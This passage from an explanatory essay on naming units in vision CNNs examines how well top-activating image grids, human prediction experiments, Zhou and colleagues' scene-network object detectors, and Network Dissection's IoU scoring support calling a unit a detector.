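| Around 7,500th (85th percentile) | Neither |

Most of this unit's responses are to B, which also accounts for 86% of its total activation, but someone who saw only the grid would call it an A detector. That label may still be roughly right about the unit's effect on the network. If the next layer reacts only when the unit's activation exceeds 14, it reacts to the unit for about 420 photographs of A and about 115 of B. The grid doesn't show whether A or B matters more to the network, because that depends on the weights above the unit.

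Nine photographs drawn at random from the 5,500 that activate the unit would mostly show B, and 42% of such samples would include no A. A viewer who wants to know about both A and B therefore needs a random sample as well as the highest-scoring patches.

The top 16 regions for Girshick and colleagues' unit included both dog faces and dot arrays, so that case is easier than the invented one. Yosinski and colleagues' channel is closer to the invented one because it responds to both dog faces and flowers, but only dog faces were in its top nine.

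### What a name takes for granted

Anyone who names a unit after its top patches makes five assumptions:

1. The strongest inputs are typical of the rest. Zeiler and Fergus describe some layer-5 channels as showing dogs on the basis of nine activations each, and they display nothing from the middle of a channel's range.
2. The image set contains what the unit responds to. Girshick and colleagues searched only PASCAL photographs, although their network had first learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a channel had come to respond to sea snakes, its grid might have shown garden hoses.
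3. What the patches have in common is what drives the unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws, and a background of leaves or sky.
4. The displayed units are typical of their layer. This is less certain for the six units that Girshick and colleagues selected than for Zeiler and Fergus's random channels.
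5. The viewer's name for the theme is the unit's criterion. For Yosinski and colleagues' face channel, the name "human face" fitted the top patches but was too narrow.

A name can be wrong if any one of these five assumptions fails. Top patches are still good evidence for a weaker claim. Even if one validation photograph in eight showed a dog, nine photographs drawn at random would all show dogs only once in about 134 million draws. So when a channel's top nine all show dogs, something that goes with dogs must excite it strongly. The assumptions are needed to get from "dogs, or something that goes with them, excite this channel most" to "this channel detects dogs".

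### Sorting a unit's top thousand images

Looking at more of a unit's strongest inputs is one way to check whether they are all of one kind. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took the top 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images for each hidden unit they studied, or the top 1,000 patches if the unit's receptive field was smaller than the image. For the invented unit, the top 1,000 would contain about 480 photographs of A and 520 of B, so the second kind of stimulus would be obvious.

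Nobody wants to look through 1,000 images per unit, so Nguyen and colleagues sorted them automatically. They worked with CaffeNet and proceeded as follows:

1. Describe each image by the activations of all the units in the same layer. In a convolutional layer, use all the channels at one position.
2. Place the images on a flat map with t-SNE.
3. Divide the map into a chosen number of clusters, which they call facets.
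4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from that average instead of from random noise.

This gives one synthetic image per facet. In the first two layers, a unit's facets did not differ noticeably. From the third layer on, they differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers in the number of objects and eventually the kind of object. In the last layer, the score for "grocery store" had facets for rows of fruit and for the front of a shop. We would expect this, because the network is trained to give a high "grocery store" score to both.

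Training does not require this of any single hidden unit, so mixtures there are more informative. The synthetic image for one unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit's top 15 photographs included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be best described as a "something underwater" unit. They could not tell whether it responds to one abstract property or to several separate things, and neither the deconvnet nor another method that works backwards from the activation resolved this. Testing the unit on photographs of empty blue water and of a turtle on a beach would have been simpler.

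This unit is also evidence in favour of patch grids, since a reader could have seen the mixture in the top 15 photographs without any clustering. The published examples can't be used to estimate how often a unit looks uniform in its top nine and mixed further down, because Nguyen and colleagues picked them by hand to show how varied a unit's facets can be.

The clustering also returns as many clusters as the experimenter requests, so a unit that responds to peppers of every shade from green to red will appear to have several facets even though the shades form a continuum. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true number as an open problem. Different facets can also be related. "Ostrich" is a fair name for both a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches, even though the pictures differ.

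The synthetic images can also hide variety in what a unit responds to. For some fully connected units, searches that started from very different average images, such as a white photocopier and a truck, ended at the same yellow dog. Anyone who saw only the results would conclude that such a unit has one preferred stimulus, although its top photographs fell into separate groups.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

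Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a photograph they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, a later ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and defined a unit's activation as the average over a whole channel.

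In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. The screen also showed reference images for the channel, usually nine that activated it most and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs from the ImageNet validation set or synthetic images made with a well-known version of activation maximization. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

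| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 23 | 73% | about 65% |

Without any reference images, participants were close to chance. The result clearly favours displays of top images. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 92% correct means they knew it in 84% of trials. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

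The advantage held in most layers. People with no experience of neural networks did about as well as experts, so reading such a display doesn't seem to require special training.

The experiment also tested whether the units that researchers choose to publish are typical. Participants did slightly better on channels that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59 with photographs). An experiment with ten participants can't rule out a modest difference, but the results don't suggest that hand-picked units are badly misleading in this respect. This weakens one complaint about the six units in the R-CNN report, although the experiment used a different network.

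The 92% probably overstates how much the grids of 2013 to 2015 reveal about a unit. Those grids left out the weakest images, which three participants said were important to their decisions. More importantly, both new photographs came from the extremes. With the invented unit, a participant could get every trial right without learning about B, because the references would show A and the strongly activating photograph would almost always show A too. Borowski and colleagues say that they designed the task to measure the best possible performance, and that results might differ with less extreme photographs.

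Success in this task doesn't require a correct name either, because the participant only has to judge which photograph looks more like the strong references. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and didn't know how the participants had done it. People can apparently match images to a channel without anyone being able to say what the images share.

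### Which part of the photograph matters?

A participant who picks a photograph of a bird over one of a car may still not know whether the channel responds to feathers or beaks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using a method much like Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most. In the other, it was where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more.

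To succeed, a participant has to find the part of the photograph that drives the channel. The experimenters recruited 323 people online and divided those who passed their quality checks into five groups of 50, each with different reference images. The two first authors also took the test, to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | The two experts |
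|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Nine top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Top photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

Top photographs raised accuracy by only seven percentage points, and even that may overstate what participants learned about the channel. Someone who ignored the references could get 63% right by always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, or by always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform region.

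The blurred photographs are the condition most relevant to comparing crops with projections because, like a projection, they showed participants where in each reference photograph to look. The cue made no difference, and marking the right region may not be enough if that region still contains an eye, some fur and part of an ear.

The task was hard for reasons unrelated to the references. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the activation, so even a person who understood the channel well might have struggled. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. The square also had a fixed size, so it often can't have fitted the crucial part exactly. The absolute scores therefore mean less than the comparison between conditions. But that comparison is disappointing too, since seeing a channel's nine top photographs made most people little better at identifying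 what mattered in a photograph than seeing no references.

### What happens below the top?

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the simpler task of choosing between two photographs and extended it to nine networks and 767 units. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. At least 63 people completed trials for each network, and 30 different people completed trials for each unit.

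With top photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The 2020 experiment's main finding, that top photographs help people predict which of two extreme photographs activates a unit, therefore holds well beyond one network. But units in the same network differed greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to how far to trust a particular grid.

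Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks by using new photographs that activated the unit less strongly, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of its activations. They kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and almost to chance with synthetic references. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do, yet people who had seen the top nine could no longer predict that response well.

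The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one, so a very clear grid of top-scoring patches doesn't mean that the unit's ordinary responses will be equally clear.

The invented unit shows one way such a drop could happen. Its references would all show A. At the 99th percentile, 63% of the photographs would show B, and at the 95th almost all of them would, so the references would not help a participant.

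Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump at high activations. They inferred that photographs that excite a unit moderately probably do so for the same reasons as those that excite it most.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a smooth tail can contain responses to two unrelated kinds of stimulus. The invented unit's 500 responses to A overlap with the upper end of the 5,000 responses to B, so they don't form a separate bump either, and the combined curve falls steadily from 10 upwards. The plotted units also came from a different network than the two units in the harder task.

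The drop may instead come from averaging each activation over the whole channel. A photograph with one small dog in a corner gives a much lower average than a close-up, even if the response at the dog's position is just as strong. In that case the unit's criterion stays the same, and people just have more trouble spotting it. This problem would be smaller for grids that rank single positions, such as those of Zeiler and Fergus. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, viewers can't predict a unit's more ordinary responses from the top nine photographs alone.

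### Checking a name against all the images

In these experiments, people compared pictures with other pictures. Published claims about units usually consist of a name, such as "dog face", which has to be tested differently, usually by showing people the top images and asking whether the name fits.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of why a unit's top-scoring images aren't enough to identify what it detects. A unit is active for pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct name is "pet", but "animal" also fits all three pictures that activate the unit. A person who sees only those three has no reason to prefer either name. A grid of top images leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are the pictures that rule out "animal".

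They turned the example into a pair of checks on measures of how well a name fits. A good measure should give a lower score after they randomly delete half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and after they add extra labels, which makes it too broad. Of 18 measures, only five passed both checks. Measuring the fit on top images alone was among those that failed. (How often a unit responds without the concept, and how often it misses it, is a question in its own right.)

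One of the five is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept, calculated over all the images. For the invented unit, different names would get the following correlations:

| Name | Correlation with the activation |
|---|---|
| A | 0.44 |
| B | 0.86 |
| A or B | 0.97 |
| 1.6 × A + B | 0.98 |

The name that all nine top patches support comes last by a wide margin. The final row gives A more weight because the unit responds to it 1.6 times as strongly.

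To compute the correlation, someone must label each image according to whether the concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that labelling a whole data set for one unit and one name would cost about $600. Their online raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If such raters looked for A in all 50,000 photographs, they would correctly mark about 435 and wrongly mark more than 6,400.

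One study chose images unevenly and corrected for it afterwards. An image-recognition model that was cheap to run first estimated where the concept was present. Raters then mostly saw images that, based on this estimate and the unit's activation, were likely to affect the correlation heavily. Images that were more likely to be chosen got less weight in the calculation. This reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. A better way of combining several people's ratings cut the cost by another factor of five, bringing the total for the study from $108,000 down to $720.

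With this method, Oikarinen and colleagues compared several ways of describing units in two vision networks. Weighted sums, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, did best overall, beating recent methods in which a language model writes the description. We would expect this if many units, like the invented one, respond to several things with different strengths. But a sum with several terms can fit the data more flexibly than a single phrase, so its success doesn't prove that the terms correspond to separate things in the network.

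An earlier method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a unit's activations into five bands from low to high and finds a separate description for each. On the invented unit, it would presumably find A in the top band and B lower down.

Researchers still use the older approach. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by a unit's average activation and uses a vision-language model to identify a common feature in the regions that heat maps highlight in the top 20. The study checks this procedure with a separate prediction task and varies the number of top images, but the model still receives only one image in 2,500. Replacing the human viewer with a model makes it possible to examine many more units, but it does not solve the problem of relying on extreme examples.

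Other work also includes weaker responses. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies sparse-autoencoder features, which are weighted combinations of a layer's activations learned by a second network, rather than single CNN units. A language model has to explain each feature from captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch, scaled from 0 to 10. In one example from a set of bird photographs, the captions include sky and a leaf at 6, grass at 5, and a bird's wing and feathers at 3. The sky and the leaf alone might suggest a feature for backgrounds, but the feathers don't fit that description.

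## What did the 2014 study of scene classifiers find when it looked for object detectors?

The best-known names for units from this period come from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Zhou and colleagues paid workers to name the units of two AlexNets, ImageNet-CNN, which was trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object, and Places-CNN, which was trained to classify 205 kinds of scene. Although Places-CNN was trained without object labels, workers gave object names to more than half of the units in its pool5 layer, compared with fewer than a quarter in ImageNet-CNN.

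### Why scenes make the result informative

It is hard to say in advance what the inner units of an object classifier should represent. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because they have words for those parts, but a network might do just as well with other divisions, such as the top two-thirds of a face. Zhou and colleagues argue that the parts of a scene are clearer. A bedroom is made up of objects such as a bed, a lamp and a cabinet, and these can be arranged more freely than the features of a face. A bed can stand against any wall, while a nose is always near the eyes. If a network breaks scenes into reusable parts, objects are therefore a sensible choice.

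A CNN can learn to classify scenes without learning to detect objects. Earlier programs recognised scenes from their textures or from a coarse summary of the whole layout, and a CNN is flexible enough to learn either method. Antonio Torralba, a senior author of the study, said in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* that the network might also have used "parts of scenes that don't make any sense", such as corners or pieces of objects. If units for whole objects appear, they are therefore evidence about how the network recognises scenes.

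Places-CNN was trained without object labels, but its scene labels still carried information about objects. A photograph labelled "bookstore" almost certainly contains books, so training rewards any feature that helps to find them. But the label doesn't separate the books from the carpet, the till and the lighting, and a unit that responded to all of these together would also help to recognise bookstores. Lamps are a more striking case because they appear in bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms, and no scene label corresponds to them.

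### What the whole network relies on

Before looking at single units, Zhou and colleagues compared the two networks layer by layer. They ran 100,000 images from the ImageNet test set and 108,000 from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, through both networks. For each layer, they took the 100 images with the highest total activation and counted how many came from ImageNet. If a layer had no preference, about 48 would come from ImageNet.

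In pool2, 55 of the top 100 images for ImageNet-CNN came from ImageNet, compared with 47 for Places-CNN. With only 100 images, either number could easily be chance. In the last layer before the class scores, the numbers were 78 and 24. The lower layers of the two networks therefore respond to similar images, while the higher layers are specialised for the kind of photograph they were trained on. These counts don't show whether that specialisation consists of units that detect objects.

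Zhou and colleagues then tried to find out what Places-CNN needs in order to recognise a scene. They started with a photograph that it classified correctly and simplified it:

1. Divide the photograph into segments.
2. Try removing each segment in turn, and see how far the score for the correct scene falls.
3. Permanently remove the segment whose loss lowers the score least.
4. Repeat until the network no longer gives the correct answer.

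The parts of the image left just before the failure are roughly the minimum the network needs. The study removed the other parts by editing the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixels themselves, a standard computer graphics technique that avoids leaving a hard-edged hole.

In the first version of the experiment, a program found the segments automatically. The simplified bedrooms usually kept the region of the bed, and the simplified art galleries kept the paintings. In the second version, the segments were objects that people had outlined in SUN photographs, so Zhou and colleagues could count what survived:

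| Scene | What the simplified images kept |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 96%, shelves 96% |

A wall usually takes up at least as much of the picture as the bed but remained only about a third as often, so the bed's size alone doesn't explain why it remained.

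It is less safe to conclude that the network doesn't use an object that is missing from the simplified image. Suppose either a bed or a bedside lamp is enough for the network to answer "bedroom". The procedure can remove the lamp with little effect on the score while the bed is still there, and then it has to keep the bed. The 87% is therefore evidence that the bed is often enough together with whatever else remains, but not that the network ignores lamps.

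Zhou and colleagues concluded that detecting objects is an important part of how the network recognises scenes. The experiment suggests this, but the same result could occur without any unit that detects beds. The second version could only keep or remove whole labelled segments, so its results were always lists of segments. If the network had recognised bedrooms from the texture of bedspreads, the procedure would still have kept the bed. Tanaka had simplified images while recording from a single cell, so he learned something about that cell, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the score for a scene, which depends on every unit in the network.

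### Measuring what a unit can see

To study single units, Zhou and colleagues first needed to know which part of an image each unit responds to. The theoretical receptive field of a pool5 unit is too large to be much help, so they measured the empirical one as follows:

1. From a set of about 200,000 images, half objects and half scenes, pick the images that activate the unit most.
2. Make many copies of each image, each with one small patch of 11 × 11 random pixels covering part of it. Successive copies shift the patch by three pixels, which gives about 5,000 copies per image.
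3. Run every copy through the network and record how much the unit's activation differs from its activation on the original. A large difference means that the covered spot matters.
4. Assemble the differences into a map of the image, called a discrepancy map.
5. Shift each map so that the position where the unit responded most strongly is at the centre, and average the maps.

The fifth step is necessary because a channel applies the same filter everywhere in an image. A lamp may activate it at the top left of one photograph and at the bottom right of another, so without the shift the average would be blurred across the whole image.

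This is a more thorough version of the grey-square experiment by Zeiler and Fergus, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as simpler than the deconvnet. It sends nothing backwards through the network, so it avoids the problems with switches and discarded negative signals. But it takes a lot of computing time, since ten images for one unit require about 50,000 forward passes.

The measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in the higher layers. The table gives the side length of each square in pixels. The last column compares the area of the average field in Places-CNN with the theoretical area.

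| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, later explained why this happens. A pixel near the centre of the field can reach the unit by many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge by very few. For example, take a row of pixels and five layers of filters, each three positions wide. The unit at the top covers 11 pixels, and the numbers of paths from them are

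1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5, 1

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 51 × 51 = 2,601 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths, and the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows linearly, so the pixels with most of the influence occupy a shrinking fraction of the field.

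The proof covers simplified networks whose weights are equal or random. Training also affects the size of the effective field. When Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes, its field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, out of a theoretical 505. But ImageNet-CNN and Places-CNN had nearly identical fields after training on very different photographs, which suggests that their shared architecture largely determines the size.

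The measured size also depends on the size of the covering patch. A large square can hide which detail matters, as with the Pomeranian's face. But if a unit responds to a long row of books, covering a single book with a small patch may hardly change the unit's activation, and the map will make the books look less important than they are. The figure of 72 pixels is best read as the area in which small details affect a typical pool5 unit.

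### How the workers named the units

Zhou and colleagues showed only the regions where a unit's activation was above a threshold, at the size of its empirical receptive field, and hid the rest of the image. Girshick and colleagues had outlined a region that covered up to three quarters of each crop. Showing less of the image makes it easier to tell what a unit responds to, because a viewer might see a lampshade and a bit of wall instead of half a bedroom.

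They showed these segmented images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images with the highest activation and did three things:

- name the theme they have in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines";
- mark the images that don't fit the theme;
- assign the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes.

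The share of images that fit the theme is the unit's precision for that theme. To catch careless work, the task included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could not submit an answer without marking all three as misfits. Zhou and colleagues kept the units with a precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer.

Slides that Zhou and colleagues made to present the study give some examples from pool5 of Places-CNN:

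| Unit | Name | Level | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Legs | Object part | 96% |
| 76 | Ocean | Scene | 93% |
| 13 | Lamps | Object | 84% |
| 112 | Pool table | Object | 70% |
| 22 | Dinner table | Scene | 60% |

The last two fall below the cut. They also show how much the classification depends on wording, since workers classed one table as an object and another as a scene. A broader name can also raise a unit's precision, because more images fit it. Suppose that a unit's 60 images show 42 electric lamps, 10 candles and 8 other things. The unit would have a precision of 70% with the name "lamp" and would miss the cut, but the same unit would pass at 87% if it were named "light source".

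This protocol still improved on earlier work. Zeiler and Fergus had described their own pictures, and Girshick and colleagues had chosen which units to show. The 2014 study had people outside the research group name enough units to compare layers and networks, and it recorded which images did not fit the names.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether other people would accept the names given to units in 2014. They showed raters 15 highly activating images for each unit of Places-CNN, with the important patches highlighted, and asked whether the unit's 2014 name described most of them. In the fifth convolutional layer, which has the same 256 filters as pool5, raters agreed with the names of 194 units. A second group of raters accepted 91% of those 194 names, so both groups accepted the names of about 177 units, or 69% of the layer.

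Agreement was lower in the other four layers, where the second group accepted 76% to 83% of the names. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the work, textures and other simple patterns are harder to label. In that comparison, raters saw the human names mixed with program-generated names and didn't know which was which.

So the names were not arbitrary choices by individual workers. However, the raters only had to approve a name, which is easier than independently coming up with the same one, and they too saw only images that strongly activated the unit. Their agreement confirms that the name describes those images, but it doesn't correct for the ways those images misrepresent the unit's other responses.

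### What the units responded to

In both networks, workers' names for simple elements, colours and textures were common in pool1 and pool2, while names for objects and scenes became more common in conv4 and pool5. Zeiler and Fergus had described the same progression, and this study added a rough count. Places-CNN had a greater share of high-level names in conv4 and pool5 than ImageNet-CNN.

According to the slides, 151 of the 256 units in pool5 of Places-CNN detected objects, compared with 59 in ImageNet-CNN. According to the study's text, 115 of the Places-CNN units did not detect objects, which would leave 141 that did. By either count, Places-CNN had more than twice as many object detectors as ImageNet-CNN.

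The count of 151 object units is more puzzling. If about 60% of the units in each layer passed the precision cut, roughly 154 units in pool5 did. If 151 of them were object units, almost none would be left for things like the ocean and legs. Either the count includes units below the cut or "object" has a broad meaning here. The second is plausible because Zhou and colleagues matched the workers' labels by hand to the categories in SUN, which include walls. So the 151 units probably don't all detect things like beds and cars.

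Several units often had the same object label. In Places-CNN, there were 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each seemed to respond best to a particular appearance, such as one type of lamp, or people at a certain size or doing a certain activity. ImageNet-CNN had 15 units for dogs, or 23 counting those for parts of dogs, which is unsurprising since many of its training classes are animals.

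The comparison doesn't show that scene labels are better than object labels at producing object units, because the two networks were trained on different photographs as well as different labels. The size of objects in those photographs may explain some of the difference. Units in both networks respond to areas of about the same size, roughly 70 pixels across in an image 227 pixels across. ImageNet photographs tend to show one object prominently, and if a dog fills the frame, an area of that size may contain only its head, whereas a lamp in a photograph of a bedroom fits inside it whole. Some units in ImageNet-CNN may therefore have been named after parts, and similar units in Places-CNN after objects.

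Later visualizations by Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2017), in *Places*, are consistent with this explanation. They ran 100,000 held-out images through the two networks and looked at the top three for each unit. In the fifth convolutional layer, ImageNet-CNN had more units for parts such as the heads of dogs and people, while Places-CNN had more for beds, chairs and buildings. They also used activation maximization to synthesise images for units in a newer scene network and found them very similar to the segmented photographs. This is a useful check because the synthetic images didn't come from the ranking, but some of their realism came from a second network that had learned to generate realistic images.

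Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the 115 units without objects. The network may not have finished learning, or these units may represent textures or parts that complement the objects. They say they can't rule out that the network uses other representations in combination with objects. Torralba told MIT News that the remaining units either detect objects poorly "or we just don't know what they are doing". Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, said in the same article that many visual things have no convenient name. A unit that responded reliably to such a thing could easily fail the workers' test, because workers first had to put the theme into words.

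### Why those objects and not others?

A network might develop units for whatever it sees most often, or for the objects that help it tell scenes apart. These predictions differ for something like a wall, which is in nearly every indoor photograph but doesn't distinguish a bedroom from an office. A bed is less common, but it identifies the room as a bedroom.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two explanations using 8,220 SUN photographs from the same 205 scene categories, in which people had labelled all the objects. For each kind of object, they counted how often it appears and how many scenes it identifies better than any other object does. They then compared both counts with the number of pool5 units named after that object.

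The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was and 0.84 with how useful it was for classifying scenes. Squaring these correlations shows that frequency on its own accounts for 29% of the variation and usefulness for 71%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network largely identifies the most discriminative objects automatically, and that detectors will emerge only for objects that are informative for the task.

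This is the most interesting result in the study because it connects the units to the purpose of the training. If workers had just read familiar objects into vague images, we would expect their names to follow how common the objects are, with no obvious reason to track usefulness so closely. The exact correlation is less certain, because a few objects with many units, such as buildings, influence it heavily, and because it comes from a single trained network. At the time of the MIT News article, the group was retraining the network from scratch to see whether the same objects would appear again.

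A correlation also can't show that usefulness causes the units to form. One could test this by training a network without images of bedrooms, hotel rooms and similar scenes and checking whether bed units still form. Le and colleagues had run a similar test by removing faces from their training images.

### From top images to "detector"

Calling a unit a "detector" implies that it responds when its object is present and stays quiet when it is absent. The workers' precision covers only 60 images out of about 200,000, so it doesn't measure how the unit responds to the rest. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One unit had 59 Monarch butterflies among its top 60 images, a precision of 98%, but the full set of photographs included 1,241 Monarch butterflies. The precision figure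 doesn't show whether the unit responds to the other 1,182.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the units whose names matched a category in SUN as object detectors. They ran each unit on SUN photographs and compared the regions it marked with the outlines people had drawn around the objects. They reported two scores, the Jaccard index and average precision. The Jaccard index, which R-CNN also uses, measures overlap by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. Average precision summarises a unit's performance as the threshold for marking a region is lowered. A lower threshold finds more of the objects but also lets in more mistakes, so a unit scores well only if it finds most of the objects before it makes many mistakes.

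Zhou and colleagues report that many units performed very well and call this strong evidence that the units detect those objects. It is stronger evidence than the workers' labels because average precision falls when a unit misses objects, and the people who outlined the objects in SUN didn't know which regions the network would mark. The test also supports the study's claim that one forward pass can both name a scene and locate some of its objects, whereas R-CNN had to run its network separately on every region proposal.

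A unit can locate an object correctly and still have a low overlap score if it marks only part of the object. Suppose a unit marks a square of 72 × 72 pixels in the middle of a bed that measures 200 × 100 pixels. The unit has located the bed, but the Jaccard index is only 5,184 / 20,000, or 26%. Low overlap may therefore reflect the size of the receptive field rather than a failure to recognise the object.

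Missed objects are a more serious problem for the name "detector", and the study's finding about lamps suggests how they could arise. Suppose each of the six lamp units responds to a different sixth of all lamps. The top 60 images for each unit would all show lamps, so every unit would have a precision of 100% and the workers would label each one a lamp detector. Yet each would miss five lamps out of six. Even if the six together detected lamps very well, it would be misleading to call any one of them a lamp detector. Later studies directly measured how often real units miss objects and give false alarms.

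## Do these units pass as object detectors when misses and false alarms are counted?

To use a unit as a lamp detector, one picks a threshold and treats any activation above it as the answer "lamp". Four numbers then describe how well the unit does:

- Precision is the share of photographs above the threshold that contain a lamp.
- The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of photographs with a lamp that are above the threshold.
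- The false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without a lamp that are above the threshold.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that contain a lamp and are above the threshold, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. It is another name for the Jaccard index.

Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 photographs contain a lamp. An invented unit might do as follows at three thresholds:

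| Threshold | Lamps above it | Other photographs above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57 | 3 | 95% | 5.7% | 0.006% | 5.7% |
| Medium | 400 | 490 | 45% | 40% | 1% | 27% |
| Low | 800 | 4,900 | 14% | 80% | 10% | 14% |

At the high threshold, only the unit's 60 top-scoring photographs count, as in the 2014 study of scene classifiers. The unit easily passes that study's 75% precision cutoff but misses 943 of 1,000 lamps. A lower threshold finds more lamps, but photographs without lamps outnumber those with lamps by 49 to 1, so a 10% false-alarm rate produces six times as many false alarms as hits.

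IoU is useful because precision and hit rate can each be perfect for a wrong name. For the pet unit that Oikarinen and colleagues describe, the name "animal" has perfect precision, and the name "dog" has a perfect hit rate, because every dog activates the unit. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they ask how well the name predicts the unit's activity.)

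### How Network Dissection names a unit

Bau and colleagues based their 2017 method, Network Dissection, on IoU, but they counted pixels instead of photographs. They treated each unit as a program that outlines one kind of thing and compared its outlines with labelled ones. The labels came from Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images that they assembled from five existing data sets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The method works as follows:

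1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Choose the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that the marked and labelled regions share, and the pixels that at least one of them covers. Add up both counts over all the images and divide the first total by the second.
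5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 4%.

Misses and false alarms lower the score because the pixel counts are added across photographs before dividing. Suppose a unit marks 2,000 pixels in a photograph where an airplane covers 3,000, and 1,000 pixels overlap. The IoU is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. If the unit also marks 2,000 pixels in a photograph without an airplane, the IoU falls to 1,000 / 6,000, or 17%. If it then misses an airplane of 4,000 pixels in a third photograph, the IoU falls to 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%.

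Counting misses and false alarms is a much harder test than naming what 60 top images show, and it needs no workers once the labels exist. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes a random weighted mixture of units whose top patches showed heads very consistently, but whose IoU over the whole data set was less impressive.

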